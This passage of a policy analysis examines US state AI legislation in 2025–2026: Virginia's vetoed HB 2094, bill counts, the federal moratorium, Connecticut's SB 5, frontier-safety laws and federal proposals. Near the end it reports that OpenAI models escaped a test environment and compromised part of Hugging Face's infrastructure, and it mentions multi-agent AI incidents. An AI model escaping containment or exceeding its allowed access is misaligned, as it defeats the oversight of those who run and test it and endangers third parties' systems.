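Some accounts of the veto include a compliance cost of nearly $30 million. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) credits the figure to unnamed "industry analysts". National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives no source and places the figure between two sentences about the veto message. A reader could easily think the estimate was Youngkin's, but his message doesn't contain one.

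A much larger figure, $290 million, comes from a February 2025 estimate of what compliance could cost by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, cited it in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) when he urged Youngkin to veto the bill. The smaller figure could come from a separate estimate or from a misplaced decimal point, which would turn $290 million into $29 million, or nearly $30 million. Either way, it is weak evidence of what the bill would have cost.

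Renee Ding, who manages a fund for Democratic candidates, replied to Kovacevich in Cardinal News (2025) that the industry's figures "border on fraud," but she did not offer her own estimate. She also argued that the bill was narrow, had been written with plenty of industry input, and would give people recourse when an algorithm made a mistake.

Ding called Colorado's AI Act a strong precedent, while Kovacevich pointed to Governor Polis's doubts about it and to legislators who were already considering weakening it. As Volokh argued, an early law can clearly change what people think of the next one, but Colorado's gave arguments to both supporters and opponents.

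Maldonado said before the veto that she was ready to reintroduce the bill in 2026. She wanted rules in legislation because those "don't expire depending on who's in office" (Washington Examiner, *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*, 2025). Youngkin's successor, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger, has taken a harder line on AI companies. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* created a task force to respond to risks "being foisted on Virginians" by these companies.

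Virginia legislators were still planning AI regulation in the fall of 2026. By October 9, they had approved priorities for regulating chatbots, with a focus on children and mental health (Thompson, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*, 2026). On October 13, the legislature's audit commission made recommendations for AI regulation, and Delegate Cliff Hayes said Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, *Delegate*, 2026).

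### Can a warning that people heeded be refuted?

Like Colorado's Act, both bills were broad from the first draft, so they mainly help show whether that Act made similar laws elsewhere more likely.

Ordinary politics may explain both outcomes. In Texas, the sponsor rewrote his bill after companies complained, and in Virginia, a Republican governor vetoed a bill that had passed on Democratic votes. In *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*, Levi and Ridgway suggested that AI regulation might be becoming a partisan issue. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who favors such regulation, told Pluribus News that nobody had expected red states like Texas to pass strong AI laws in 2025. If he is right, Texas may never have been close to copying Colorado.

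Opponents of the bills can reply that officials pulled back only because they heeded the warnings. The Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI* credits Youngkin's veto with averting a "regulatory crisis." If that is true, the absence of a crisis doesn't prove the warnings wrong.

But it doesn't prove her right either. Opponents can't cite the veto as support for their warning if they also say it can't count as evidence against it. By making that reply, they also give up the strongest version of the warning, Andreessen's "inevitability." If trade groups' letters and one governor can stop the second law, there is less reason to refuse the first.

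A more modest warning, that one state's AI law makes similar laws elsewhere more likely, could still be true. Suppose Colorado's Act raised the chance of a similar law in Virginia from 10 to 40 percent. The warning would be true even though the Virginia law would probably still fail. Virginia's bill passed both chambers, so its chance was probably not tiny, but that doesn't show how much of the chance was due to Colorado.

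It also matters which warning officials heeded. In January 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued against the Virginia bill by warning of a patchwork of state laws, a concern about many states acting. In a February letter asking for a veto, Crenshaw (2025) argued for the Chamber that the bill itself would put small businesses at a disadvantage. In his veto message, Youngkin repeated the argument about small businesses and never mentioned a patchwork or other states' laws.

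The governor may have had the patchwork of state laws in mind, since politicians don't always give all their reasons and jobs are easier for a governor to talk about than regulatory theory. Staff memos, early drafts of the veto message, or meeting notes from the weeks before the veto could show this. On the public record, though, he heeded a warning about the bill's cost rather than a slippery-slope warning.

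Texas legislators removed the assessments and risk policies that companies had complained about, but they let the attorney general demand documents after one unsworn complaint. If they had mainly been worried about a growing regulator, they would probably have limited that power first.

Comparing officials who heard similar warnings would help as well. Polis shared many of the industry's worries in 2024 and signed Colorado's bill anyway. Virginia may offer a closer comparison in 2027, with the same industry groups and a different governor. If Spanberger signs a bill like HB 2094 over their objections, the governor's party will look like a better explanation of the 2025 veto than the warnings. If she vetoes one and says she fears a patchwork, opponents will have the kind of evidence missing from Youngkin's veto message.

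## How many state AI laws were there, and did frontier-safety laws lead to them?

By late November, state legislators had introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, but only 26 of the new laws put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Colorado, Texas and Virginia had all acted on their broad AI bills before California enacted the first frontier-safety law, so frontier-safety laws did not lead to those bills. There is better evidence that frontier-safety laws lead to stricter rules for the same few developers.

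### Why the counts differ

The 2025 figures come from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which defines AI bills broadly enough to include budget items, study committees, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Other trackers use narrower definitions. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses a Brookings count of 260 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) contrasts a Vanderbilt University database with IAPP's tracker, which leaves out bills that apply only to government or to a single industry.

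| Count for 2025 | As of | What it includes | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | November 21 | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt, cited by Winters and Weiland | August 11 | All AI bills active that year | 1,065 | 219 |
| Brookings, used by Dawson and colleagues | June 27 | Measures related to AI | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | October | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | 20 |
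| IAPP, cited by Winters and Weiland | July | General rules for private organizations | 56 | 6 |

The counts differ partly because of their dates, but more because of their definitions. Brookings counted 22 enacted measures as of June 27, 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) put the number of AI laws at 121 four days later.

By MultiState's figures, 12 percent of the bills introduced became law (MultiState printed 10 percent, apparently by mistake). Of those laws, 19 percent put duties on private developers or deployers, so about one bill in 44 (2.3 percent) became a law of that kind. Nearly half of the 136 laws dealt with deepfakes, and 19 covered only the government's own use of AI.

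Legislators still introduced 79 percent more bills and enacted 37 percent more laws than the year before, when MultiState counted 635 bills and 99 laws. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* later gave full-year totals of 1,208 bills and 144 laws.

Brennen's count is the most useful for 2026 because he compares it with the same date in 2025. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier, and the number of states enacting any had fallen from 39 to 29. Counts of introduced bills are much less consistent. In March 2026, MultiState's count was 1,561, according to a copy of its tracker on Longterm Wiki (2026), while Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited just over 800 from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

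Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested the claim of "1,000+" state AI bills in 2025 by reading the bills and other people's analyses. He estimated that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. He also said that about 80 percent of state bills never become law. Applied to 1,000 bills, his estimates leave 600 about AI, 60 with requirements for developers, and perhaps 12 that pass. That is close to the 10 laws in the two developer categories of MultiState's 2025 list. For frontier AI, Adler said he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered.

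### The moratorium and what became of it

The larger number was politically useful. In the spring and summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for 10 years by adding a moratorium to the budget bill. States that refused to comply would lose money from a $42 billion broadband program, according to a June fact-check by Poynter (2025). The Senate dropped the moratorium. Most of the bills it would have blocked were going to fail anyway, but a week later Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the measure would have stopped more than 1,000 bills "in their tracks" and called them a "legislative tsunami."

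Ball also wrote of a "torrent" of more than 1,000 bills in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's Up With the States?* (2025). Winters and Weiland cite his more careful estimate that only a few dozen were substantive regulation.

Republicans tried again that November and failed again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump's executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override state rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the idea by citing 1,200 state bills and saying that states were going "in fifty different directions." Hayden (2026) responded in *Patchwork or Consensus* by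 counting laws instead of bills. He examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal yet for frontier safety, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that it made the whole draft harmful. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and none had reached the floor. As of early December, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and the three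 leading frontier AI proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### Do the enacted laws conflict?

Critics of state regulation can accept these low percentages because a developer usually releases the same model across the country, so one demanding law in California can affect customers in Ohio. Adam Thierer of R Street, whom Winters and Weiland quote, predicted that California and New York would "take the lead in shaping national AI policy." The startup group Engine made a related argument in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), writing that the main problem is inconsistency rather than any single rule. A company with users in a dozen states could face different obligations in each.

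This is a better argument than the one from bill counts, and it can be checked. Two laws strictly conflict if one requires something the other forbids. Adler asked critics to identify such conflicts, and there don't seem to be any among the laws companies complain about most.

A retailer that uses software to score job applicants in Denver, Hartford and Dallas would face three different laws. Colorado's replacement law will require a notice, an explanation for rejected applicants, and a chance to correct data and get human review. Connecticut's 2026 law will require a notice that names the software and describes the data it uses. Texas bans intentional discrimination but requires no notice from private employers. The retailer could write one notice that meets both Colorado's and Connecticut's requirements and offer human review in all three cities.

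Companies can combine chatbot rules in the same way. California's law requires a reminder for minors every three hours, and Connecticut's requires operators to tell minors every hour that they are talking to a machine. An hourly message that also suggests taking a break should satisfy both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says some companies might use Connecticut's shorter interval for everyone.

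Combining rules still costs money. The retailer's lawyers have to learn that Connecticut covers software that "meaningfully alters" a decision, while Colorado has its own test, and they have to check both again after every legislative session. This burden falls hardest on small companies, but it is an ordinary expense of doing business in several states, and companies already bear it for taxes and employment law. Some of the hundreds of laws could still directly conflict, especially once regulators begin interpreting them.

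### Where the high-risk AI bills came from

No frontier-safety law could have caused Colorado's AI Act, Virginia's HB 2094 or Texas's HB 149, because all three came before the first such law. Colorado's governor signed the AI Act in May 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that summer. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), the bill would have required risk assessments for highly advanced models, set up oversight, and created a public computing resource. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and signed SB 53, the first frontier-safety law, a year later. By then, Virginia's governor had vetoed HB 2094 and Texas's governor had signed HB 149. New York's governor signed the second frontier-safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

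The high-risk AI bills came from sources other than SB 1047, though SB 1047 might have influenced other states even as a proposal. Colorado's legislators worked from Connecticut's SB 2, and the sponsors in both states belonged to the multistate working group described earlier. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, probably influenced the bills too. Ball wrote in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* that the state framework was "more like the European Union's AI Act than it is different."

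Some of the wording in other states' bills came from a company. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills, one of them reportedly written by Workday, which sells human resources software. The test for high similarity was whether at least 10 sentences of a model closely matched a bill's text. Nine state bills met this test for Workday's model, five in 2024 and only one in early 2025. Connecticut's SB 2 did not meet it, although journalists had earlier reported similarities. The study did not use Colorado's Act as a model, so its results cannot show how many states copied that law.

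Dawson and colleagues found that most of 2025's high-risk AI bills followed Colorado's Act, and that bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland did so closely. The Georgia, Iowa and Maryland bills died in committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee that August. MultiState found that no state enacted a bill of this kind in 2025. In July 2026 Brennen described a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Opponents were therefore right that legislators would copy Colorado's bill, but the copies did not become law.

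Chatbot laws are much better evidence that states copy each other. California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and by July 2026 another 14 states had enacted similar ones, eight of them under full Republican control. Brennen notes that most built on the first two laws but differed on issues such as age verification and parental supervision. Trump's December order may have encouraged this, because it listed child safety among the subjects states should remain free to regulate. But the first chatbot laws were about self-harm and sexual content, and legislators did not need a frontier-safety law to think of regulating those.

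### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut's SB 2, the original high-risk AI bill, failed in 2024. The state Senate passed a new version in 2025, but it failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he feared it would hamper innovation. In 2026 Lamont signed SB 5, which he had written with the attorney general and Senator James Maroney, according to his office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

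SB 5 has 39 sections, on subjects from chatbots to layoffs, but no general framework for high-risk AI. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that its employment rules require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination." From October 2027, a Hartford retailer would have to tell applicants about its scoring software, but would not have to test whether the software screened out more women than men. If an applicant sued under existing discrimination law, though, the retailer could not use the software as a defense, and a court could consider whether the retailer had tested for bias.

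So SB 5 is less strict than SB 2, even though Connecticut went from having no such law to having a long one. An opponent would have been right to predict that Connecticut would keep trying until something passed, but not that the strict version would eventually pass.

Connecticut's SB 5 is also the closest thing to a direct test of widening, because it combines rules for ordinary businesses with text from frontier-safety laws. It takes terms such as "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" from SB 53 and RAISE but uses them only to protect whistleblowers at frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the employment section to other sources, including Colorado's 2024 Act, California's privacy regulations and a New York City law on hiring software. If SB 53 had led Connecticut to regulate ordinary employers, that section should have shown its influence.

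### Stricter or wider?

Newsom's 2024 veto message offers some support for widening. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used for critical decisions. California's legislature could have responded with a much broader bill, but it sent him SB 53, which again put its main duties on the largest developers, and he signed it.

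In late 2025 two bloggers argued over where frontier-safety laws lead. One of them, Scott Alexander, distinguished SB 53 and RAISE from laws like Colorado's in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that a frontier developer might spend $25 million on the required safety tests, about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a leading model, and raised the figure to 1 percent to allow for delay and complexity. He thought Colorado's Act would do more damage because it would put paperwork on schools, hospitals and small businesses that only wanted to use AI. He conceded that activists "start out with small asks, then move up to larger ones," and predicted that they would next ask for outside safety audits and location checks for AI chips.

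Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that regulations mainly ratchet up. He cited financial rules after 2008, aviation rules after the September 11 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration. He also doubted that anyone could measure the cost so precisely. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5 percent of its staff, he wrote, but slows the company down by far more than that. This is a fair objection to Alexander's 1 percent figure, since a few weeks' delay can matter more to a developer than the auditor's fee.

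Krishnan's use of Colorado is weaker. He wrote that Alexander's case depends on model-level rules not affecting businesses that use AI, "despite Colorado showing they already do." But Colorado's Act was a high-risk AI law, not a model-level rule. It shows that businesses are affected by rules written for them, as Alexander himself had said. To show spillover, Krishnan would need a case in which SB 53 or RAISE put duties on a hospital or shop, or delayed a model that it was waiting for.

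Colorado's 2024 Act was also a poor example of a ratchet, because a lighter law replaced it. Utah's SB 332, another law on Krishnan's list, fits his view better. It postponed the expiry date of Utah's AI disclosure law to July 2027.

Alexander's forecast did rather well. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a frontier-safety bill that added yearly audits by outside firms to duties like those in SB 53 and RAISE. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* also reported that policymakers had "doubled down" on frontier models after the first such bills became law. But the added duties still fell on frontier developers. New York, meanwhile, narrowed its law in March 2026, when the governor signed amendments that limited the term "large frontier developer" to companies above a $500 million revenue threshold, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

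### Congress in late 2026

Federal proposals became stricter much faster. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By December the three major proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

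FRONTIER is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. SAFE has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

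A critic could describe this as the predicted slope, from SB 53's reports in 2025 to licensing and limits on research a year later. State laws may have helped by giving Congress definitions and a starting point. They may also have made companies and Republicans more willing to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption, which was part of the June draft. But that motive doesn't explain the December proposals well, because none of them would override stronger state laws.

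The year's AI incidents are a more convincing cause. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. In July, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) reports. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding standards, citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts.

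The Trump administration's behavior also suggests that the incidents and the new capabilities prompted regulation. The administration had opposed state frontier-safety laws throughout, so SB 53 probably did not persuade it to regulate. Yet by July it had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds, and in December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.
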